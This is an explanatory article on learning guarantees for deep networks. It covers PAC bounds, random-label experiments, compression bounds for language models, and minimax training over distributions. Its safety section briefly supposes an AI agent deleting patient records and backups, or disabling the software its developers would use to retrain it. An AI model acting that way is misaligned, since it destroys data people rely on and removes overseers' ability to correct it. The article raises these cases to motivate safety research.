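# Worst-case guarantees for deep learning, and minimax training over a family of distributions

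## What a learning guarantee promises

A worst-case guarantee for a machine-learning system covers its behaviour for every member of a stated set of inputs or circumstances, whereas an ordinary guarantee covers only its average behaviour. Deep learning, the method behind today's language models and image classifiers, has few worst-case guarantees. A deep network is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which training changes until the network does well on a set of examples. Learning theory can sometimes bound the trained network's average error on further examples of the same kind, but this does not determine how the network will behave on rare inputs, in a changed setting, or against someone looking for its weak spots.

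One proposed remedy is a guarantee that covers more than the average case but not every conceivable input. The designer specifies a family of circumstances in which the system must behave acceptably, and trains it for the worst of them. The proposal has no single author. Its objective comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that hold up when the data are uncertain. Much of its statistics comes from multi-distribution learning, which fits one model to several sources of data at once. Its concern with catastrophe comes from alignment theory, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. All three fields use the vocabulary of ordinary learning theory.

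### Inputs, losses and risk

A classifier of medical scans, for example, takes a scan as input and outputs "tumour" or "no tumour". The label is the correct answer, established later by biopsy. A loss function scores each output against the label. The simplest, zero-one loss, is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

Other loss functions weight mistakes by how serious they are. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a fire alarm in a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner, where calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. A missed fire is then 1,500 times as bad as a false alarm, and the ratio would be higher for a more expensive house. A missed tumour is likewise worse than an unnecessary biopsy, and somebody has to choose the loss assigned to each.

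A distribution gives the probabilities of the inputs a system may receive. For one hospital, it describes how often each kind of scan appears and with which diagnosis. Risk is the expected loss under a distribution, which here is the average loss the classifier would approach if it kept reading scans from that hospital indefinitely. Nobody knows the distribution, so nobody can compute the risk. The developer can only compute the average loss on a sample, say 10,000 labelled scans. This average is called the training loss, or the training error when the loss is zero-one.

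The hypothesis class H is the set of all functions the learning method could return. For a network, each setting of the weights gives one hypothesis. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) picks the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, and ordinary training approximates it. ERM is used in the hope, as *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) puts it, that risk and training loss are similar enough for the minimiser of one to almost minimise the other.

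A low training loss can be partly due to luck. Seldin compares learning to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Similarly, a hypothesis chosen because it did best on the training scans can have a training loss well below its risk. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the training loss.

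The usual remedy is a test set of fresh scans that played no part in choosing the model. The average loss on those scans, called the test error, is an unbiased estimate of risk as long as nobody uses it to choose a model. If a developer dislikes the test score, tries another method and keeps whichever scored better, the test set has become part of the selection process and the better score is no longer an unbiased estimate.

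### Probably approximately correct

*A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) first stated the classical learning guarantee precisely. The guarantee requires a procedure that runs in feasible time and, with high probability, returns a rule that errs on only a small fraction of cases. It was later named "probably approximately correct" (PAC), where "probably" allows for an unlucky sample and "approximately" for some remaining error.

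Valiant illustrated the idea with an urn containing ten types of marbles in unknown proportions. The goal is to draw a sample in which the missing types together make up at most 1 percent of the urn. By his formula, about 2,900 draws are enough to succeed with probability above 99 percent, whatever the proportions. The sample can miss a type that makes up half a percent of the urn without violating the guarantee.

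For a finite hypothesis class the PAC guarantee takes a short form. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every hypothesis h in H satisfies

risk(h) ≤ training loss(h) + √( (ln|H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2n) )

Here n is the number of training examples, |H| is the number of hypotheses, and δ is the chance of a misleading sample that the developer will accept. The loss must lie between 0 and 1. With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 scans and δ = 0.05, the logarithms are 6.91 and 3.69, their sum divided by 20,000 is 0.00053, and the square root is about 0.023. A classifier with 4 percent training error therefore has a risk of at most 6.3 percent, unless the sample was among the misleading 5 percent.

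*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) proves this two-sided form of the bound in two steps. The first step concerns a single hypothesis, fixed before anyone sees the data. Its losses on the n scans are like tosses of a biased coin, and by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that their average differs from the true bias by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²), or about 1 in 20,000 for ε = 0.023 and n = 10,000.

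The second step accounts for the fact that ERM picks its hypothesis after seeing the scans, so the estimate has to be sound for all 1,000 candidates at once. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is at most the sum of the separate chances, 1,000 times 1 in 20,000, which is 0.05. Skipping this step is an error. *When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (2026) cautions that the formula for one fixed classifier is not automatically valid when the same sample is used to both fit and evaluate the classifier.

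Searching 1,000 hypotheses instead of testing a single one raises the gap only from 0.014 to 0.023, and searching a million would raise it to 0.030. Halving the gap takes four times as many scans. A stronger assumption helps more. If some member of H labels every scan correctly and training finds a hypothesis with no training errors, a second bound in Zhao limits the risk to about 0.001 for the same numbers.

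The logarithm stays small only while the class is modest in size. Seldin imagines predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an even date. There are 2n students, n of them are in the sample, and H contains every possible assignment of answers. ERM memorises the students in the sample, makes no training errors, and can only guess about the rest, so its risk is at least a quarter. In this case the square-root term stays above 0.8 however large n is. Large networks have a version of this problem, which the next section discusses.

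The bound also requires losses to lie between 0 and 1, so a gap that looks small can be useless when one kind of mistake is far worse than the others. To apply the bound to the fire alarm, we have to divide all its losses by 3,000,000. A gap of 0.023 on that scale is 69,000 kroner per decision, whereas an alarm that always called the brigade would cost at most 2,000.

### Where the assumptions enter

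The proof assumes that the training examples are independent draws from one distribution, and that the cases the system handles later come from that same distribution.

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent draws. If the 10,000 scans are 100 near-identical images from each of 100 patients, the sample contains only about 100 independent draws, and the gap it guarantees is 0.23 instead of 0.023.

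The "risk" in the guarantee is measured only on the fixed distribution that produced the training data. This is easy to misread because the PAC guarantee holds for any distribution. Valiant allowed the distribution to be arbitrary, but the learner is trained and evaluated on the same one.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data distribution in training and the one in use. In Seldin's example, the accuracy of a language model trained on The Wall Street Journal can drop dramatically when it is applied to Twitter, although both are in English. Sometimes the system itself causes the shift, as when engineers reroute traffic because a program predicts network congestion, and the predictions stop being true. The problem may be permanent in medicine, where the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) warns that each new patient might lie outside the training distribution.

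### Four promises, from weak to strong

The PAC guarantee is a promise of low average risk on one distribution. Developers could ask for more.

A guarantee could require low loss on most inputs, allowing the loss to exceed a tolerable level on no more than, say, 1 percent of them. Under zero-one loss this is the same as low average risk, since the risk is the fraction of wrong answers. With graded losses the two can differ. An average loss of 0.01 is compatible with a loss of 0.5 on 2 percent of inputs, which would violate the guarantee if 0.5 is above the tolerable level. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) applies the idea to small disturbances of an image, requiring a classifier to withstand most of them rather than all. When the requirement was robustness to 99 percent of disturbances, the paper's method beat every baseline by six percentage points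 on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs.

A stronger guarantee is low risk on every distribution in a stated set, such as the patient populations of all the hospitals that will use the classifier. The strongest is low loss on every input. Both are worst-case guarantees. Formal verification, which proves properties of a program mathematically, can guarantee low loss on every input for some networks. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* describes such proofs as generally difficult to obtain, because the tools scale badly and need assumptions about the environment. It describes probabilistic guarantees as more feasible, though they may miss rare events.

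The table gives invented figures for one classifier at two hospitals. Hospital A supplied the training data, and hospital B has many older scanners. Suppose 0.05 is the highest acceptable loss.

| Kind of scan | Loss | Share at hospital A | Share at hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear image, new scanner | 0.01 | 90% | 50% |
| Blurred image, new scanner | 0.05 | 9% | 9% |
| Image from an older scanner | 0.30 | 0.9% | 40.9% |
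| Metal implant hides the tumour | 1.00 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Average loss (risk) | | 0.017 | 0.133 |

At hospital A, the classifier comfortably meets the guarantee on average risk, and its loss is acceptable on 99 percent of scans. It fails the guarantee covering both hospitals because its risk at B is 0.133. It is also always wrong on patients with implants. These patients add only 0.001 to the average risk at A, far less than the 0.023 margin in the PAC bound, so a developer watching the average would hardly notice the errors. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) warns that excellent average performance can conceal rare but severe failures like these.

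*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) uses conditional value-at-risk, the average loss over the worst fraction τ of cases. This average under one distribution is also the highest risk over all distributions that multiply no case's probability by more than 1/τ. At hospital A, for example, the worst 1 percent of scans have an average loss of 0.37, so 0.37 is also the highest risk over all patient populations that multiply no scan's probability by more than 100. Setting τ to 1 gives ordinary risk, and shrinking it towards 0 gives the worst case over everything that can happen under the distribution.

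Such reweighting can make rare scans common, but it cannot introduce a scan that had probability zero, such as an image from a machine not yet on the market. Löhr and colleagues also worry that if the developer's estimate of the distribution is wrong, the true one may lie outside the reweighted set, and the worst case over that set then offers no protection. They therefore take the worst case over all the distributions that the training data leave plausible.

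Minimax training chooses the model whose highest risk over a stated family of distributions is lowest. Suppose a second classifier has a risk of 0.025 at hospital A and 0.037 at hospital B. ERM on A's scans would favour the first classifier, whose risk there is 0.017, while minimax training over both hospitals would choose the second, whose highest risk is lower. The second may still be wrong about every patient with an implant, because each hospital has too few of these patients for the errors to noticeably raise its average risk.

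## Why standard bounds say little about deep networks

Minimax training and ERM both use training losses as stand-ins for risk. For a deep network, the PAC bound does not guarantee that the two are close, even on fresh examples from the training distribution. The bound on the gap was 0.023 for 1,000 hypotheses and 10,000 scans. The hypothesis class of a network with a billion 16-bit weights contains up to 2 to the power of 16 billion functions, so ln|H| is about 11.1 billion. With a million training examples, dividing by 2n gives about 5,545, and the bound on the gap is the square root of that, about 74.

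The loss cannot exceed 1, so a guarantee that risk exceeds training loss by at most 74 is uninformative. A bound is vacuous if it is no lower than the largest value the loss could take. Some papers also call a bound vacuous if it is no better than random guessing. The developer would need about 555 billion examples to bring the guaranteed gap down to 0.1.

### Measuring a class without counting it

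Counting hypotheses is a crude way to measure the size of a class. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, and a class with real-valued weights is infinite even if every function in it is simple. Learning theory therefore has subtler measures.

The VC dimension, named after Vapnik and Chervonenkis, is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane have VC dimension 3, because a line can split three suitably placed points in all eight possible ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen. In the generalisation bound, the VC dimension roughly replaces ln|H|. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, cite a bound of this type that grows with (depth × width)/√n. For a network 5 layers deep and 1,024 units wide, trained on 60,000 images, that ratio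 is about 21, ignoring a constant factor.

Rademacher complexity depends on the actual training inputs. Toss a coin for each input to give it a label of +1 or −1, and find the function in the class that agrees best with the coins. In symbols, the complexity is the average over coin tosses σ of

max over h in H of (1/n) Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

Rademacher complexity is near 0 if no function in the class can match random labels better than chance, and 1 if some function always matches them perfectly. For zero-one loss with two classes, the bound adds about this much to the training error. A very large class could still have low Rademacher complexity if all its functions were smooth enough. Whether the bound is informative for deep networks depends on how well they can fit random labels.

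### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took the 50,000 training photographs of CIFAR-10, which fall into ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one. They kept the photographs, networks and training settings the same. Although the labels now had nothing to do with the pictures, the networks learned them almost perfectly, and training took only a small constant factor longer. The team did the same with ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

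| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR-10 | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | True | 100% | 76.07% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | Random | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | True | 99.53% | 59.80% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | Random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Networks trained on random labels did no better on test data than guessing, which is 10 percent accurate for CIFAR-10 and 0.1 percent for ImageNet. The networks even reached zero training error when random pixels replaced the photographs. When only some of the labels were random, the networks fitted those too, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

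Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n inputs, where d is the number of values in each input. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, this comes to about 102,000 weights, far fewer than the 1.6 million in the small Inception network.

The experiment rules out explanations based on bounds that depend only on things the relabelling left alone, such as the number of weights, the architecture or the images. On random labels, the small Inception network has a generalisation gap of about 0.90, so any bound that holds there must be at least that large. A bound that depends only on those unchanged things has the same value for the true labels, where the real gap is 0.14. The VC dimension and the Rademacher complexity of the full class both fail for this reason, and the Rademacher complexity must be close to 1. Uniform stability, which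 limits how much replacing one training example can change the trained network's loss on any input, also fails because it does not depend on the labels.

Developers use regularisers, which discourage complicated solutions, for example by penalising large weights. These could keep training from searching the full class, but in the experiments they improved test accuracy only moderately and did not reliably prevent memorisation. Small Inception scored 89.05 percent on the CIFAR-10 test set with a weight penalty and randomly cropped training images, against 85.75 percent without either. Inception V3 still fitted 91 percent of ImageNet's random labels with two regularisers switched on, although AlexNet with a weight penalty failed to fit CIFAR-10's random labels.

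*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains why the random-label experiment also counts against the possibility that training can reach only a small "effective" class of simple functions. If the effective class were simple, the networks could not have fitted the random labels, and the high risk would have appeared as high training error. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) adds that a proof that training converges may reveal nothing about generalisation, because training also converges on random labels.

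The experiment does not rule out explanations that depend on the labels. Training on true labels may produce much simpler networks than training on random ones, and a bound could be based on that difference.

### When restricting the class is not enough

After 2016 many researchers tried to derive such bounds, mostly from the size of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter found that some of these bounds get larger with more training data, when they should get smaller. They trained networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, updating the weights after every image. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, while two published bounds rose by a factor of almost 5. The weights moved further from their starting point as the dataset grew, which raised the bounds more than the extra examples lowered them. The problem was less severe when each update used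 a larger batch of images.

Nagarajan and Kolter traced the problem to uniform convergence, the technique behind nearly all these bounds. A uniform convergence bound limits the largest gap between risk and training loss over a whole class, as the second step of the PAC proof did for 1,000 hypotheses. Smaller classes give better bounds, so they considered the smallest class that could work, which contains only the classifiers that training actually returns on data from the true distribution. They constructed a case in which even this class gives a vacuous bound.

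Each input in their construction has a short signal part and a long noise part. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The signal part is 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part consists of D numbers, many more than there are training examples, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 32/D. Its squared length is therefore about 32.

The classifier is linear, so it multiplies each number in the input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the total. Training starts with all weights at zero and takes one step per example, which adds the input times its label y to the weights. After training, the weights on the signal part are 2nu, which points in the right direction. The weights on the noise part are the sum, over all training examples, of each example's noise times its label.

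On a fresh example, the signal contributes 4y to the total, and the noise contributes a random amount with standard deviation 32√(n/D). With a thousand noise coordinates per training example, this standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier gets only about one fresh example in 25,000 wrong. On a training example, the noise contributes a further 32y because the weights contain a copy of it. The total is then about 36y, so the training error is zero.

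If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the training set and keep the signals and labels as they are, the total for each example becomes about 4y − 32y = −28y, which has the wrong sign. The classifier therefore gets every example in this reversed dataset wrong, even though it is almost perfect on fresh data. The reversed dataset is exactly as likely to occur as the original, because the noise follows a symmetric bell curve.

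A uniform convergence bound may exclude a fraction δ of possible datasets as misleading, but it must exclude the same ones for every classifier. A classifier trained on a dataset's mirror image gets every example in the original dataset wrong. If δ is at most a quarter, then for at least half of all datasets, neither the dataset nor its mirror image is excluded. The bound must therefore hold when a classifier is trained on one and evaluated on the other. In that case the risk is nearly 0 and the measured error is 1, so the bound must be at least about 1.

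The same thing happened with an actual network. Nagarajan and Kolter trained a two-layer network, 100,000 units wide, to distinguish points on two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. Test error fell as the training set grew. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, and the network misclassified the entire new dataset. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn boundaries that are simple on a large scale but have many microscopic irregularities around the training points.

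The construction has limits. It relies on a measured error far above the risk, whereas a developer worries about one far below it. A bound only on how far the risk can exceed the measured error would escape the argument, but existing techniques bound the gap in both directions. Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds, discussed below, are also nearly vacuous in their settings. Their result does not cover training with an explicit penalty on the weights. Setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with few weights and a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

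### Comparing the measures, and what no measure can do

A vacuous bound might still be useful if it ranked networks correctly, with lower values for those that generalise better. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on more than 10,000 image classifiers in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (2019). They varied seven hyperparameters, including depth, width, learning rate and optimiser, trained every network to the same training loss, and computed 40 complexity measures for each.

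They scored each measure with Kendall's coefficient, which is 1 if the measure ranks every pair of networks in the same order as their generalisation gaps, −1 if it always reverses the order, and around 0 if the two are unrelated. A measure can score well by accident. In their experiments, one that captured only a network's depth would have scored 0.362, so they also compared networks that differed in a single choice and averaged the results. On this stricter score, the depth measure fell to 0.11.

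Many measures based on the size of the weights correlated negatively with the gap. One bound, based on how much each layer can stretch its input, had a very strong negative correlation. Measures of sharpness, the amount by which training loss rises when the weights are slightly disturbed, did best overall. Even so, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) points out that two of the study's measures, which combine sharpness with the size of the weights, scored only 0.360 and 0.398. A score of 0.398 means ranking about 70 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 50 percent for random guessing.

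Better proofs might yet produce better measures, but in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023) proved a limit to this. They considered bounds that use only the training set, the hypothesis class and the hypothesis the algorithm returned. They required such a bound to be tight, meaning close to the true risk, for every distribution and learning algorithm.

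The class from the previous section contains all possible answers about 2n students. Suppose an algorithm is trained on n of the students and returns a function h that is right about all of them. The function could also be right about the other n, making its risk 0, or wrong about all of them, making its risk one half. The training set and h are the same in both cases, so any formula that estimates the risk from them gives the same number, which is off by at least a quarter in at least one case. The general theorem covers any class whose VC dimension is at least twice the number of examples. For such a class, every formula of this kind is off by about an eighth or more for at least 49 percent of combinations of algorithm and distribution.

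Taking the algorithm into account helps only partly. An algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function is easy to assess, because its training error is a fair estimate of its risk. But Gastpar and colleagues prove that for sufficiently rich classes, an algorithm that learns well on certain tasks cannot have a bound that is tight on all distributions. One of their examples uses parity functions, which depend on whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd or even. If an algorithm learns enough of these functions, no bound can stay within a quarter of its true risk for every distribution.

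Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that it is debatable which published bounds these theorems cover. The theorems still allow a bound to be tight if it assumes something about both the algorithm and the distribution. A developer with fresh data can also measure the error directly, however large the network is. Gastpar and colleagues object that such a measurement offers little insight into why the network generalises, whereas a good bound would predict which networks will generalise.

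### Paying for a network by the length of its description

The PAC proof divides the permitted failure probability δ equally among all hypotheses, so the bound's penalty is the same for a simple network as for the most complicated one. The shares don't have to be equal, because the developer can give each hypothesis h a weight P(h), called its prior probability, before seeing the data, as long as the weights add up to at most 1. Hypothesis h then gets a share δP(h) of the failure probability.

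By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the risk of h exceeds its training loss by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for ε gives the gap for h. The failure probabilities of all the hypotheses still add up to at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis satisfies

risk(h) ≤ training loss(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) )

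If all the priors are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is just ln|H| and the bound is the same as before. But the developer can instead fix a code for describing networks and let P(h) be 2^(−B), where B is the number of bits in the description of h. These priors add up to at most 1 as long as no description is the beginning of another. The term ln(1/P(h)) becomes 0.693B, which doesn't depend on the number of weights in the network. With a million examples and δ = 0.05, a network that fits in about 29,000 bits, or 3.6 kilobytes, has a gap of at most 0.1. At most 2^29,000 networks have descriptions of that length, and they are the effective class, however many others the architecture could represent.

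This bound passes the random-label test. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels from ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them, because someone with the images and the network can recover the labels. The gap term is then at least 1.07, so the bound is vacuous, as it should be. A much shorter description may exist for the true labels.

PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from a single network to a probability distribution Q over networks. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence from P to Q, which measures how far training has moved the distribution from the prior. Low sharpness makes these bounds tighter. If a network works about equally well when its weights vary a little, Q can be spread out, so fewer digits of each weight count toward the bound.

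In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained non-vacuous bounds for networks with millions of weights and only tens of thousands of training examples. They built on a method that Langford and Caruana had applied to tiny networks in 2001, adjusting Q, the distribution over weights, to make the bound as low as possible. The bounds apply to networks that draw their weights at random from Q, not to the fixed-weight networks that developers normally use.

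### Bounds for language models

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its usual loss is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. This loss has no upper limit, since p can be arbitrarily close to 0, but the bound needs one. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) solves this by mixing the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing, so that each of the V possible tokens has a probability of at least α/V.

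They also needed short descriptions of the model, so they started from random weights that anyone can regenerate from a short seed and let training change those weights only in ways that a much smaller set of numbers determines. Describing the model then takes only those numbers. For GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 124 million weights, they obtained a bound of 96.4 percent on the error in predicting the next token. Random guessing has an error of 99.99 percent, so the bound is barely non-vacuous. Compression also damaged the model, which often wrote ungrammatical text. Its loss on held-out documents was 10.5 bits per token, against 4.35 for the ordinary version.

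The sample in that bound consists of whole documents, because the tokens within a document are not independent. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead by using an inequality for sequences in which each step may depend on earlier ones. This made n so much larger that they could use ordinary models and compress them only after training, by storing each weight in fewer bits. Their largest models are from Meta's LLaMA2 family, and the data for them contain 1.2 trillion tokens.

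| Model | Compression | Unit of data | Bound on next-token error | Bound on bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Fewer bits per weight only | Documents | 100% | 70.76 |
| GPT-2 small | During training | Documents | 96.4% | 12.12 |
| GPT-2 small | After training | Tokens | 74.8% | 7.61 |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 47.5% | 4.28 |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 47.9% | 4.51 |
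| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights | 2 bits per weight | Tokens | 58.3% | 6.39 |

Random guessing would need 15.62 bits per token with GPT-2's vocabulary and 14.97 with LLaMA2's.

The formula explains most of the difference between the smallest and the largest LLaMA2 model. At 2 bits per weight, the model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 billion bits, which adds about 0.06 to its training error. For the model with 70 billion weights, the added term is about 0.20. The larger model makes fewer errors on the training text, but the improvement is too small to make up for its longer description.

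These token-level bounds limit the average loss that would result from keeping every context in the training text and redrawing only the token that follows it. They do not cover new contexts, which are what users supply. The paper argues that the bounded quantity is still informative, since most contexts allow many continuations and a model cannot simply memorise them. Across GPT-2 models of different sizes, an estimate of this quantity had a 97.9 percent correlation with accuracy on other tasks. This is good evidence that the quantity tracks useful ability, but the bounds do not guarantee that relationship.

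### Why training would find simple networks

Some researchers think results like these remove much of the puzzle. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that the supposedly strange behaviour of deep networks follows from soft inductive biases. Unlike a hard bias, which excludes some hypotheses (for example, by allowing only straight lines), a soft bias allows all of them but favours some. For example, a statistician might allow any polynomial but penalise large coefficients on the higher powers. The model can then fit complicated data when necessary, but the penalty favours a simple fit when one is adequate.

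Wilson applies this to benign overfitting, in which a model fits the noise in its training data and still predicts well, and to double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. He points out that PAC-Bayes bounds allow any number of weights as long as the prior favours some solutions over others. Gaussian processes, a much older method, behave like deep networks when some labels are wrong. In both, the prior assigns a lower probability to the training labels as more of them are altered. This probability is closely tied to PAC-Bayes bounds.

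This convincingly explains how large models can generalise at all, but not why the networks that training finds for real data should be among the preferred ones. Wilson accepts that deep learning is different and mysterious in other respects. Several theories from 2026 attribute the preference to different sources.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, attribute good generalisation to the architecture. They consider a learner that has no preference for simplicity and picks its weights uniformly at random from all the settings that fit the training data. Suppose that a small network, w units wide and d layers deep, could have produced the labels. A large network of width W and depth D can imitate the small one in an enormous number of ways, because most of its weights can vary without changing the output much. Settings that imitate the small network therefore greatly outnumber those that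 fit the data but generalise badly. With n training examples, the random learner's error is at most about wdWD/n, up to constants and logarithms. The large network has about W²D weights, so the bound in effect replaces one factor of W in the weight count with the much smaller wd.

No one could run this learner in practice, and the main theorem assumes that the labels contain no errors. Madhow and Wang give a version for data in which a fraction ε of the labels is wrong, with an error bound of order Wε, where W is the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide with 1 percent wrong labels, Wε is 10, which is vacuous because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

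Litman and Guo (2026) study the course of training in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*. A change in the weights that reduces the error on one example also shifts the predictions on others. They divide the possible changes in the training predictions into a "signal channel", along which training reduces the loss, and a "reservoir", along which it does not. They prove that the error remaining in the reservoir has no effect on any test prediction. Within the signal channel, the effect of real patterns grows in proportion to training time, while the random effects of individual batches partly cancel out, so their total grows only with the square root of training time.

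When the loss is quadratic, such as the squared difference between prediction and label, the changes in the training predictions exactly determine the changes in the test predictions. In an experiment, the test changes calculated this way had a correlation of 0.991 with the actual changes and a relative error of about 17 percent. The exact result does not hold for the logarithmic loss, which language models normally train on. The division into channel and reservoir also depends on the training run, so a developer cannot use the theory to determine in advance how well a network will generalise.

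Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, returns to stability and compares two training runs whose data differ in one example. If each training step shrinks the difference between the two predictors, or adds little to it, the final difference is small and so is the expected generalisation gap. Katende also proves that this kind of stability cannot explain every case of good generalisation, because in some cases of benign overfitting, replacing a single example changes certain predictions substantially although the risk remains small.

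*Conjugate Learning Theory* (Qi, 2026) treats every learning task as estimating the probabilities of the labels given the input. Its bounds depend on the largest possible loss, on how much information the network discards, and on how uncertain the label remains given the network's internal features. The theory assumes a finite set of possible inputs, which is true of digital images but gives little information about how many of them a network will handle correctly.

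More than one of these theories can be right, since each identifies a real mechanism under its own assumptions, as Zhao observes of deep learning theory in general. But none of them yet lets a developer calculate a tight bound on the risk of an ordinary large network trained in the ordinary way.

Compressing a network or testing it on fresh data can still sometimes certify that it generalises well. Testing takes less work and gives a tighter bound. Both certificates concern average performance over one distribution, so they can miss rare failures like those of the scan classifier on patients with implants.

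## Why low average error is not enough for safety

A tight bound or a large test set may show that a system's risk is low. The argument for demanding more has three premises. Some errors do irreversible harm, so even one is too many. Deployed systems receive inputs unlike those in training. Errors may also be concentrated in the decisions where they do the most damage, rather than occurring at random. Each premise has its critics, and the argument depends most on the claim about irreversible harm. If no single error did much harm, developers could let the system make mistakes on new inputs and then retrain it.

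### Errors that nobody can undo

A hospital can repeat a scan if the classifier's answer looks odd, but some mistakes cannot be undone. For example, an AI agent that maintains the hospital's computers might delete the patient records and their backups. Alignment researchers worry most about errors that prevent people from correcting the system, such as disabling the software that its developers would have used to retrain it.

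Even an error rate of 1 in 10,000 produces an average of 100 errors over a million decisions. If one error in a thousand is irreversible, the chance of at least one irreversible error is about 10 percent. If every error is irreversible, the rate has to be below about 1 in 100 million to keep that chance under 1 percent.

Testing can hardly establish such a low failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests all succeed is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 tests, that bound is about 3 in 10,000. To be equally confident that the rate is below 1 in 100 million, the developer needs about 300 million tests without a failure.

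Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, compares the amount of training with the amount of use. Suppose a system behaves acceptably for n training steps and then takes m steps in use, with the same unknown failure probability at every step. If all values of that probability were equally plausible beforehand, the chance of at least one failure in use is m/(n + m + 1). With equal amounts of training and use, this is about a half. Reducing it to 1 percent takes 99 training steps for every step in use, which is hard to achieve for a system that many people use every day.

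The chance of a disaster falls quickly with the number of failures it requires. Under the same assumptions, the chance of at least k failures is about (m/(n + m))^k. With ten training steps for every step in use, the chance of at least one failure is 9 percent, and the chance of at least two is 0.8 percent.

Engineers can often arrange for a single error not to matter, by keeping backups, holding risky actions until a person approves them, or letting several systems vote. If five systems each err on 1 percent of decisions, independently, the majority errs on only about 1 in 100,000. *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (UK AI Security Institute, 2025) mentions averaging over many outputs as a simple way to avoid relying on any one of them. But five copies of the same network tend to fail on the same inputs, so their errors are not independent. If they always fail together, the majority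 errs on 1 percent of decisions, the same as a single copy.

Whether occasional errors are tolerable therefore depends on how the system is used. The institute has sketched a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) for AI systems that learn to answer honestly by debating. The developer has to defend four claims, one of which is that answering correctly most of the time is enough for safety.

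### Inputs that training did not cover

The calculations so far assume that the system meets the same distribution in testing and in use. Ben-David and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, bounded the damage when it does not. Take a classifier with two possible answers that learns at hospital A and works at hospital B. Under zero-one loss, every hypothesis h in H satisfies

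risk at B(h) ≤ risk at A(h) + d + λ

The first term is the ordinary risk, which the developer can estimate from labelled scans at A. The term d measures the difference between the two hospitals relative to the hypothesis class H. The rate at which two hypotheses disagree can differ between A and B, and d is the largest such difference over all pairs in H. The term λ is the lowest sum of the risks at A and B that a single hypothesis in H can achieve.

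The proof compares h with h*, the hypothesis that achieves λ. At B, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement at B exceeds their rate at A by at most d. At A they can disagree only where at least one is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their risks at A. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

In the earlier table of scans, images from older scanners made up 0.9 percent of the total at hospital A and 40.9 percent at hospital B. Two hypotheses that disagree on exactly those images disagree at rates that differ by 0.40 between the hospitals, so d is at least 0.40. If we read the losses in the table as error rates, the classifier's risk at A is 0.017 and the bound on its risk at B is at least 0.417, while its actual risk at B is 0.133.

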